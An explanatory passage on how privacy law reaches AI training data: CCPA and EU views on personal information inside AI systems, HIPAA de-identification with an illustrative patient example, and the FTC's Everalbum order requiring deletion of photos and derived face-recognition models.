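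Since 2025, the California Consumer Privacy Act has explicitly stated that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. In the EU, the same conclusion depends on the EDPB's opinion and a case-by-case assessment.

Health providers have a more precise standard. Under the federal health privacy rules known as HIPAA, a clinic can treat a record as de-identified if it removes 18 listed types of identifier, including names, phone numbers and exact dates, and doesn't know that the remaining information could identify the patient. A scanner can search for the listed identifiers, but removing them isn't always enough. If a clinic knows its town has only one retired ferry captain, it can't treat Marta Nowicka's record as de-identified while that detail remains. The rules bind clinics, insurers and their contractors, so they could apply to a physiotherapist who contributes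 a patient's details but usually not to the project that receives them.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against unfair or deceptive practices, including broken privacy promises. In a 2021 settlement, it required the photo-app company Everalbum to delete users' photos and the face-recognition models built from them. The order bound only Everalbum, but it shows that a US company that misleads its contributors may have to delete the model as well as the data.
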